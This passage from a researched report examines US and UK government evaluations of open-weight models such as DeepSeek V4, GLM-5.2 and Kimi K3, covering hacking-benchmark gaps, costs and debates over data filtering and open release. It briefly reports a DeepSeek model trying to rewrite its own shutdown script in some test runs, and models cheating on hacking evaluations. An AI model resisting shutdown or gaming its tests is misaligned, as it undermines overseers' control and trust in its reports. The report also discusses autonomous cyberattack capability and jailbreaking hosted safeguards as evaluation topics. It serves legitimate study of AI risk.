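Running a model privately doesn't remove the hijacking risk either. Hartford suggests watching the network connection to confirm that the weights transmit nothing, which is a fair test for a model that only answers questions. But a hijacked agent with access to someone's email can still send their password to an attacker, wherever the model is running. Hartford is right that CAISI found no backdoor or spyware, but NIST didn't claim otherwise in its announcement.

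The objection is stronger against the language around the tests than against the tests themselves. NIST's announcement cited a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads since January alongside warnings about national security, without explaining which risks depend on how people run the model. Lutnick warned against "foreign AI" in general. The cost comparison covered DeepSeek's paid service, not the free download.

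Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an October 2026 order from the Department of Homeland Security that restricts both DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing. They say it is unclear how the order will apply to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs.

How a model is hosted can greatly affect its behaviour. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approval for offering a hosted service and for releasing weights.

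CAISI's comparisons with closed models used different setups for security and capability. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested the American models' security with their developers' filters on, and the Chinese models' security without any added filters. This matches what customers get if they host the open model themselves and add nothing. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with those filters off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. Each choice makes sense for what it was testing, but the public can't get an American model with both the higher capability scores and the stronger safeguards.

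### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It called Kimi the most capable model from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It also repeated the political test with more questions and in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

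The Kimi evaluation also provides context for the warnings about DeepSeek's popularity. A month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1 in its first month.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined its benchmarks into a single scale, using a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates

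probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts the abilities into points, where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the gap was about two months according to DeepSeek's own results.

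Hartford's complaint that nobody can reproduce results from secret benchmarks matters here because DeepSeek's model did worse on tests its developer hadn't chosen, including PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. V4 scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private questions are useful because they can't have leaked into a model's training data, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's scoring. Many of CAISI's other benchmarks are public. CAISI also committed to its full set before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

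By July 2026 the tone had changed considerably. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on cost or political censorship, and it sets Z.ai's own claims beside CAISI's results. It says that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around the model's safeguards, whatever its score, and it treats the jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. This is close to what Hartford had wanted CAISI to admit about open models in general. CAISI hasn't said why its reports changed, and the newer ones still sort models by country.

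### DeepSeek's part in the tests

CAISI describes no contact with DeepSeek at any stage, and it needed none because the weights were public. For the V4 evaluation, it ran the model on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends to all users, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA. It treated Z.ai similarly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had posted on Hugging Face, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

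CAISI had a working relationship with the closed developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Such access was useful in the GLM-5.2 assessment, which used versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their filters switched off. These versions were not available to the public, so CAISI could only have got them from the companies.

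DeepSeek had no comparable arrangement, so it had no obvious way to point out mistakes before CAISI published its evaluation. Such mistakes can matter, as Singapore's low first score for Llama 3.1 showed.

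## UK and US tests of open-weight models' hacking ability

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI measured the gap in months because it treats it as the time defenders have to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have roughly that long to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model equally good at exploiting them.

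On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The weights came out four days later, so in principle the result could still have affected the release.

### How far the open models trailed

AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two open-weight models that were candidates for the best at hacking when they came out. It first gave them 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or finding software flaws. By AISI's grading, 18 of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

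The second test was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps the model completed per run.

AISI then looked for closed models with similar results. Opus and Sonnet are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5.3-Codex is from OpenAI.

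| Open-weight model | Similar closed models, short tasks | Gap | Similar closed model, The Last Ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |

AISI wrote in its summary that both open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. This is true of GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when new.

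AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Both newer models had a smaller gap on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2's gap was still within the earlier range and DeepSeek's was no smaller, so the evidence that the gap has narrowed comes mainly from the short tasks.

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It is also hard to tell why a model gets stuck on one: GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the larger gap on the range as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but GLM-5.2's stall is at least consistent with this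 view.

### Turning a score into months

AISI's calculation is simple:

lag = open model's release date − release date of the closed model that scored about the same.

Clark puts this at 4.3 months for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. The method needs no statistical model, but it depends on which closed models AISI tested and on a judgement about which scores are close enough to count as equal.

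CAISI instead starts from a model's ability score, on the scale it used for DeepSeek V4. On that scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving any given task, so a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

NIST gives Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, a gap of 199 points:

10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1.

If DeepSeek solves a task 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3), Opus 4.6 should solve it about 51% of the time (odds of about 3.1 to 3). If DeepSeek solves an easier task 90% of the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 97% of the time. The same gap in points makes a much bigger difference on the harder task than on the easier one.

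To get a lag in months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI said DeepSeek V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American lead model rose to GPT-5.5's 1,260 in those eight months:

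460 points ÷ 8 months ≈ 58 points a month.

At that rate, an error of 100 points in a model's score would change its lag by almost two months.

Progress wasn't that steady, though. The American lead grew by 261 points between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Defenders can use a lag in months to see how old the closed models matched by an open model are, but not how much better the newest closed models are or how long an open model will take to match those. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the April jump, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

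CAISI ran different tests on GLM-5.2 and also concluded that the model's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. The estimate of about four months therefore doesn't depend on one institute's choice of tasks.

### What the attempts cost

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

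The difference is so large partly because AISI compared the open models with Anthropic's biggest and most expensive models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.4 mini on general benchmarks, the costs were much closer. AISI also ran the open models through other hosting companies, so the amount it actually paid may have differed.

An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if DeepSeek succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

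### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from The Last Ones and from ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the fix and a version of V8 that still has the flaw, so the test doesn't measure whether it can find new flaws. The model has 300 turns to reach as many of 16 milestones as it can. The first is reaching the faulty code, and the last is running code of its own choosing, which counts as a full exploit. A program checks each milestone,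 so a model gets no credit for falsely claiming success.

A score is the share of all available milestones the model reached. Kimi K3 scored 32% without fully exploiting any of the flaws.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

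The zero is evidence, but not proof, that K3 can't write a full exploit. A model that could write one for one flaw in 20 would still fail on all 41 about 12% of the time. A few months earlier, in May, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, and none wrote a full exploit in the main test. GPT-5.5 wrote one when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, wrote 18.

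K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed-weight models had completed it before, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten runs. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the test gives little information about how often K3 would complete the attack.

K3's single success also shows that the apparent gap depends on the measure. K3 completed far fewer steps on average than the leading American models. But AISI had described GPT-5.5, released in April, as only the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. By July, K3, which was about to become open-weight, could do the same, at least occasionally.

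### Which American models K3 trailed

The two institutes said K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models, which the institutes didn't name, scored 76.2%. NIST had published ExploitBench scores for named models two weeks earlier, in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

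| Model | CAISI test, 8 July | Joint test, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – |
| Leading US models, average | – | 76.2% |

The average in the joint test is 19 points higher than the best score in the earlier test. Either the comparison group included models stronger than Mythos Preview, or the institutes changed how they ran the test. GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points, so the method may have changed slightly, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

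If the two sets of scores are roughly comparable, K3 was about six to nine points behind Opus 4.8 and about nine to twelve behind GPT-5.5, depending on whether K3's score needs the same three-point correction. So K3 was well behind the best American models but fairly close to these two, which were still recent. A defender who read only the headline could easily underestimate K3.

K3's place on CAISI's overall hacking scale is less certain. CAISI normally estimates a model's place from several benchmarks, but it had only ExploitBench results for K3, so it gave K3 a wider margin of error. The formula assumes that an advantage on one task carries over to all the others. If K3 was worse at exploiting browser flaws than at other kinds of hacking, its overall score is too low, and the margin of error might not reflect this.

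The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 might be uneven in this way because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused it of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have taught K3 plenty about programming but little about exploits. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot gave K3 little security training. Moonshot later removed hacking-related data from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, but that doesn't show how much of this data K3 was trained on.

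### Effort, token limits and missing defenders

AISI didn't adapt its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly in the July gap analysis. Lee and Brumley's results show how much the setup can matter. When they repeated their tests with automatic reminders, such as to submit partial work or keep going, GPT-5.5 reached the third of five difficulty levels on 22 flaws, up from 13. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, went from none to three. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because its runs had more technical failures.

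CAISI had reminders switched on when it tested GLM-5.2. Using the same setup for every model is fair in one sense, but it can favour models that respond well to that setup. Nobody has published K3 results from several setups, so it is unclear whether the institutes' setup helped or hurt K3.

Token limits can also hide ability, since a model may still be making progress when its run ends. AISI reported earlier that summer that raising the limit changes both how capable models appear and how fast the best ones seem to improve. To check whether the limit affected its short-task results, AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones, so the four- and five-month gaps don't seem to depend on the limit. The institutes didn't report a similar check for K3 on The Last Ones.

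Other features of the range make attacks easier than in practice. The Last Ones has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own when directed to do so and given initial access to the network.

The simulation's lack of alarms matters especially for a model that succeeds one time in ten. If that is its true rate and the runs are independent, the model has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Failed attempts in the simulation use only computing time, but on a real network an early failure might alert the defenders.

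Models can also cheat on these tests. Two days before the K3 results came out, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. ExploitBench protects against some forms of cheating, such as reading the grader's secrets from disk. The K3 assessment doesn't mention checking for cheating on the range, where K3's one complete run is the most striking result.

Finally, as in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models had their external filters off, which most customers can't arrange. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate CAISI test on ten ExploitBench tasks. The American models' practical advantage may therefore be much smaller than 76% against 32% for an attacker without special access to a closed model, though the measured gap is more relevant for a defender whom the developer has approved for fuller access.

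### Tests in which open models did better

Some security researchers have had better results from Chinese open-weight models. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, on ten flaws that Lebovic's team had found in systems such as an online shop and a bank. The model had to find and exploit each flaw. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. By contrast, AISI later found that even GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks and did worse on The Last Ones.

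The flaws were not public, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. This makes it harder to argue that GLM 5.1 did well only because Z.ai had tuned it for well-known benchmarks. But ten flaws is a small sample, and readers can't inspect them. Lebovic also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1, which is consistent with the institutes' finding that American models were ahead overall.

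The kind of target probably explains part of the disagreement. On ExploitBench, GLM 5.1 reached the third difficulty level for three of the 41 browser flaws, while Opus 4.7 reached it for 12. Chrome's browser engine is one of the best-protected programs in wide use, and most attacks on businesses don't require breaking it. A model that does poorly on ExploitBench could still be good at attacking an ordinary company's website.

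Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1 together found and exploited as many flaws as Opus 4.7, because each succeeded where the other failed. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. Still, an attacker can use several open models, while AISI and CAISI tested them one at a time.

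Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, tested GLM-5.2 in June and found it about as good as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating security incidents. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) argues that these results support only a narrow claim about helping with security analysis, and don't show that GLM-5.2 equals Anthropic's Mythos models at writing exploits. This seems right, because finding a flaw is a different task from turning it into a working attack. The companies' results are therefore consistent with GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench.

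Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggests that low exploit scores may not last long. Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5% and beat both. The American models' filters may have lowered their scores if Z.ai used the public versions. Z.ai limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, so the public couldn't immediately download it.

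### Access to K3 and the release of its weights

CAISI had run GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, but it could not do the same with K3 in the week after its launch. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers could not yet run or inspect the model themselves.

The institutes must therefore have used a copy that someone else hosted, most likely through Moonshot's paid API. They said only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had led them to run a selection of their tests. They may have left some out because a hosting company can see everything its customers send to a model, and CAISI's private tests would lose much of their value if a developer had a copy of the questions.

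There is no evidence that Moonshot cooperated. UK AISI and CAISI don't mention an agreement with the company, a special version of the model or a discussion of the results, and anyone could buy access to K3 through the API. The institutes did need the American companies' help to get versions of their models without external filters.

The result doesn't seem to have affected the release either. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the date it had announced before the institutes published anything. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the weights came with a restrictive licence. Nothing connects the licence to the hacking tests, and a licence can't stop criminals from using weights they have already downloaded.

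Moonshot could cite the assessment as a reason to publish K3 or to withhold it. K3 was well behind the best closed models, so publishing it would not make the strongest hacking model available to everyone. But it beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, on both tests. Publishing it would therefore give everyone permanent access to a stronger hacking model than any they could already run without supervision. The institutes reported both facts and made no recommendation about the release.

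AISI planned to run K3 through the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were public. This would let it estimate K3's own lag in months, based on many more tasks. AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but by late October AISI's list of published work didn't include results from the planned tests.

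## Whether the work changed either side's position

AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3 before the weights came out, and Moonshot still released the weights on schedule. But builders and institutes could also influence each other more slowly, by changing what the other studies, how it publishes models, or which models it thinks should be public.

Evidence that the work changed a side's position should include a dated statement or action from before the work, a different one from after it, and a reason to connect the change to the work. Moonshot's case lacks the last of these. In October 2026, three months after the institutes tested K3, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it attributed the cuts to its own release policy, and nothing suggests that it was responding to the test.

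The kind of change also matters, because a group can start researching safeguards without changing how it publishes its models, and it can publish more cautiously while still believing in open release.

### EleutherAI's case for openness

EleutherAI was arguing for release on safety grounds before AISI existed. In a 2021 essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, it said that researchers outside the big companies needed a large model to study, and that others would soon build similar models anyway. Two years later it published the Pythia models with all their training data so that researchers could study them.

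EleutherAI makes much the same case in its August 2025 post about the filtering study. It lists wider access, data privacy and transparency for researchers among the benefits of open weights, and expresses no regret about any release. It also pays new attention to safeguards, which it says "become more important" as open models approach the frontier. EleutherAI explains this change in its research agenda by pointing to stronger models, and doesn't cite any argument from AISI.

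According to Fortune, EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, had long wondered whether developers could make a model safer by filtering dangerous subjects out of its training data. AISI therefore doesn't seem to have needed to persuade EleutherAI that the question was worth asking. It did contribute people who knew how to attack models, which probably made the experiment much better.

The experiment changed one of EleutherAI's beliefs, by the group's own account. Removing almost a tenth of the data did so little damage that the group came to worry more about filtering too little than too much. But this belief is about how to filter, and it is compatible with almost any view on release.

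EleutherAI's practice changed slightly. It had published everything that went into Pythia, but with the Deep Ignorance models, the team withheld the documents that the filter had removed. The precaution was mild, because the web pages among those documents came from a public collection. The team also published the unfiltered model, which had learned the biology that the filter was supposed to remove. That model is weak and its knowledge is only a proxy for the dangerous kind, so its release is little evidence of what EleutherAI would do with a more capable one. Biderman doesn't appear to have said anything publicly since the 2025 post that departs from it.

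There is even less to compare for other builders. In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training for Ai2's Olmo models, gave a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard. In his slides, he asks whether open technology platforms are controllable (Lambert, 2026, in *Open Language Models*). Safety institutes ask this too, but without an earlier statement to compare it with, the lecture is evidence of contact between the two communities but not of a change of mind.

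### Kyle O'Brien's reassessment

O'Brien, who led the filtering and pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, showed the clearest change of mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the filtered subject or put the information in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and that his own paper had encouraged this by being too optimistic.

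The post probably dates from October, because a reader in the discussion below it mentioned that the weights of Moonshot's new model were due the following month, and Moonshot released them in early November.

O'Brien had left EleutherAI by then. Geodesic, the Cambridge safety research group he joined through a fellowship, lists EleutherAI and Microsoft as his previous employers. He described himself as building Geodesic in September 2026 and still listed it as his affiliation in November. So the reassessment comes from a former open-model builder now at a safety non-profit, and it can't be taken as EleutherAI's position.

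O'Brien's regret is mainly about the paper's emphasis, since its findings hadn't changed. He thinks it emphasized what filtering could do when it should have concentrated on how an attacker would get around filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had already warned in their abstract that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and had called for "a defense-in-depth approach", meaning several safeguards used together.

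O'Brien withdraws one argument, made in a footnote in the paper, that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help because the attacker could use the search tool directly. He now thinks this was poor foresight, the result of imagining that models would remain like the chatbots of summer 2025. By the following autumn, he was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he already knew how to code.

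Biology may be different, because a laboratory experiment can take weeks, while a coding agent can test its program within minutes. But O'Brien's experience is a good reason to doubt the footnote's assumption that most of the difficulty lies in getting the right information.

Casper's doubts had been building for a while. In a paper on open-weight safety published in March 2026, he and his colleagues pointed out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. A model that knows a subject might likewise search better than one that doesn't, which would give filtering some value even against an attacker with web access. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models, although the footnote had treated the question as more or less settled.

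O'Brien also criticised open-weight developers, who in his view were only beginning to invest in filtering, the simplest approach, and had neglected the science needed for anything stronger. He wants safeguards that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject after release, or from reasoning about it when the information is in the prompt. Nobody knows how to build these, so spending more on existing methods won't be enough.

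His view of filtering changed, and with it his view of what developers should research, but he remained broadly in favour of openness. He didn't call for developers to stop releasing weights, and he still thinks open models could be very useful to outside safety researchers, both as research subjects and as a source of AI labour if access to commercial models becomes scarce.

Readers disagreed with him. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, because they had seen little about it from open-model developers. Another had moved in the opposite direction, from pessimism about filtering to optimism.

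A third reader argued that the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor models under the same name as their good ones. O'Brien answered that Kimi K3.1 Pro was hard to dismiss as inconsequential. He thought Moonshot's own results showed that its data cuts had only a weak effect, while the headlines said the company had curbed the model's hacking ability. The reader replied that the model Moonshot was demonstrating might be impressive, but expected the released one to be less so.

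The Moonshot example supports O'Brien's concern about how the public understands filtering. It is weaker evidence that developers consider filtering sufficient, since Moonshot published the results showing how little the cuts achieved.

O'Brien is still working on filtering. By mid-November, O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had trained models from scratch without information about how an AI system might subvert the controls on it. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subversion but preserved their general knowledge of machine learning. The threat in this work is the model itself, so it matters less that someone with the weights could teach it the missing material.

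### What AISI has said about open weights

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested open-weight models since at least November 2024 but had published little about how to manage their risks. In its list of blog posts, the first title about open-weight models is from 29 August 2025, less than three weeks after EleutherAI and AISI announced the filtering study. The table compares that post with two later ones.

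| | August 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 (biological models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Transparency, testing by outsiders, a less concentrated market | Private hosting, adaptation, low cost, some kinds of safety research | Rapid advances in biotechnology |
| Risks | Harmful abilities can spread quickly and irreversibly | Permanent risk of misuse if the model has dangerous abilities | Safeguards are harder to guarantee once the weights are public |
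| Filtering | One of the two most important techniques | Not discussed separately | Among the most promising safeguards, but not necessarily durable |

The first post, UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It then rates the ways a developer can reduce the risks, and AISI describes these ratings as its safeguards researchers' best guesses. The researchers rated filtering highest for making a release safer. They favoured full-access audits, in which testers can alter the model as well as question it, for measuring the risk.

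The filtering study clearly influenced this ranking. UK AISI cites the study's finding that filtering had a tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training, along with similar results from Anthropic. However, most of the study's authors worked at AISI, so the institute was partly endorsing its own research. AISI hadn't published an earlier ranking, so it's impossible to tell how highly its researchers rated filtering before the study.

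AISI's general attitude to open weights barely changed over the next year. Its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI called open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The July 2026 post on hacking repeats the August 2025 advice in almost the same words: nothing guarantees safety, but several methods can meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination.

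The July post is more urgent, though. In it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. The urgency came from those results rather than from anything AISI had learned by working with builders.

AISI has not visibly changed its position on model release. It has never said that developers should publish every model or that they should publish none. Its August 2025 list of strategies ends with keeping high-risk systems closed but doesn't define "high-risk". The July 2026 post describes the challenge as balancing benefits with security and still offers no threshold.

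UK AISI's view of filtering did become more qualified. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues had found that about $80 of computing could undo filtering in a protein model, and AISI adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

This resembles O'Brien's change of emphasis but is more closely connected to the research. AISI had recommended filtering, tested it on another kind of model and reported a serious weakness. An attacker can probably find viral sequences more easily than good documents about biological threats, so AISI could still think highly of filtering in language models while doubting its value in biological ones.

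The remark about developers is harder to interpret because it omits their names and whether they would have released their models without a filter. Evo 2 and ESM3-open are obvious candidates, but their developers had removed viral data before the language-model study came out, so the study can't have persuaded them to.

The study was also partly meant to make release easier to justify. Yarin Gal, then one of the AISI researchers involved, told the University of Oxford that the problem was how to build models "that we can distribute to all without raising risks of misuse". Stephen Casper, also at AISI at the time, said that filtering could help open-source developers balance safety and innovation. So some people inside the institute already wanted open release to work. A developer who filters its data and cites this as a reason to publish is doing what they hoped for, though perhaps with more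 confidence than the evidence now supports.

There is little sign that the collaboration with EleutherAI became a regular arrangement. Since August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced partnerships or closer cooperation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs, and described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its list of announcements includes nothing similar for EleutherAI, Ai2 or Hugging Face. Personal links have lasted better. Geodesic says O'Brien has strong relationships with AISI, built through the filtering study, and an AISI researcher later worked with him on alignment pretraining.

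### What people from both sides agreed to study

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, comes closest to a joint statement. Four of its 22 authors list AISI as an affiliation. Others come from universities and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. One is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works mainly on its dangers.

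The builders are less well represented. Avijit Ghosh works at Hugging Face, but no author lists EleutherAI or Ai2 as an affiliation. O'Brien signed as a fellow of ERA, a research programme in Cambridge, and Biderman appears in the acknowledgements for discussing drafts. Researchers sign papers as individuals, so neither AISI nor Hugging Face has necessarily adopted the text.

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved problems in five groups.

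| Stage | What researchers don't know how to do |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Predict which harms filtering can prevent; filter well across languages, media and model sizes; predict what abilities a dataset will produce |
| Training against tampering | Remove knowledge so that it stays removed; plant false beliefs without side effects; stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
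| Testing altered models | Build reliable benchmarks; choose alterations that reveal the worst case; find the strongest attacks and defences without trying them all; test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | Keep the private part of a split model secret; make split models fast and cheap; make hardware locks or encryption practical |
| Tracing models after release | Add watermarks that survive changes to the weights; work out which model another came from; prove how a developer trained a model |

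In a split model, the developer gives users some of the layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. Users can study and adapt part of the model, and the developer can still withdraw the service. A developer could use this as a trial before a full release, though the model isn't really open-weight, since nobody else can run the whole model. Users might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers from how the model behaves.

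The five groups show AISI's influence on the wider research agenda. Casper and colleagues say they drew partly on earlier classifications, including AISI's August 2025 post, which covers all five. But a 2024 classification by co-author Elizabeth Seger, of the think tank Demos, also covers all five, so some of the people who signed the paper had been looking for ways to make open release safer before the filtering study appeared. Their agreement in 2026 is better evidence that people with similar views worked together than that opponents changed their minds.

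The paper also reviews what developers said about these safeguards. It covers the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general models in 2025, using the technical report for each one's most popular model. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version of its model, GPT-OSS. None of the reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing copies.

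The survey notes that a developer may use a safeguard without writing about it. It also can't show how developers responded to the filtering study, because several of the models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, came out months before that study. The survey is most useful as a baseline. Repeating it with the leading models of 2026 could show whether more developers now report filtering or tampering tests.

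According to the paper, better safeguards could help open models avoid a backlash, which gives developers a practical reason to care about them. The paper also acknowledges that developers might not invest, because companies have little incentive to do this research and any safeguard they develop will withstand only a limited amount of tampering.

The authors agreed on very little about release itself. They expect a good future to include both open and closed models. They write that publishing some models might enable serious misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. They don't say how to tell which models belong in which group, and they are uncertain how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

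The paper also leaves out most of what a government would have to decide, treating governance, acceptable-use policies and the withdrawal of dangerous models as outside its technical scope. AISI's own list had included keeping high-risk systems closed, but the paper's 16 problems don't include it. The narrower scope probably made it easier for so many people to sign, but it also means readers can learn little from the signatures about which models the signatories would want developers to publish.

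### American policy and the events of 2026

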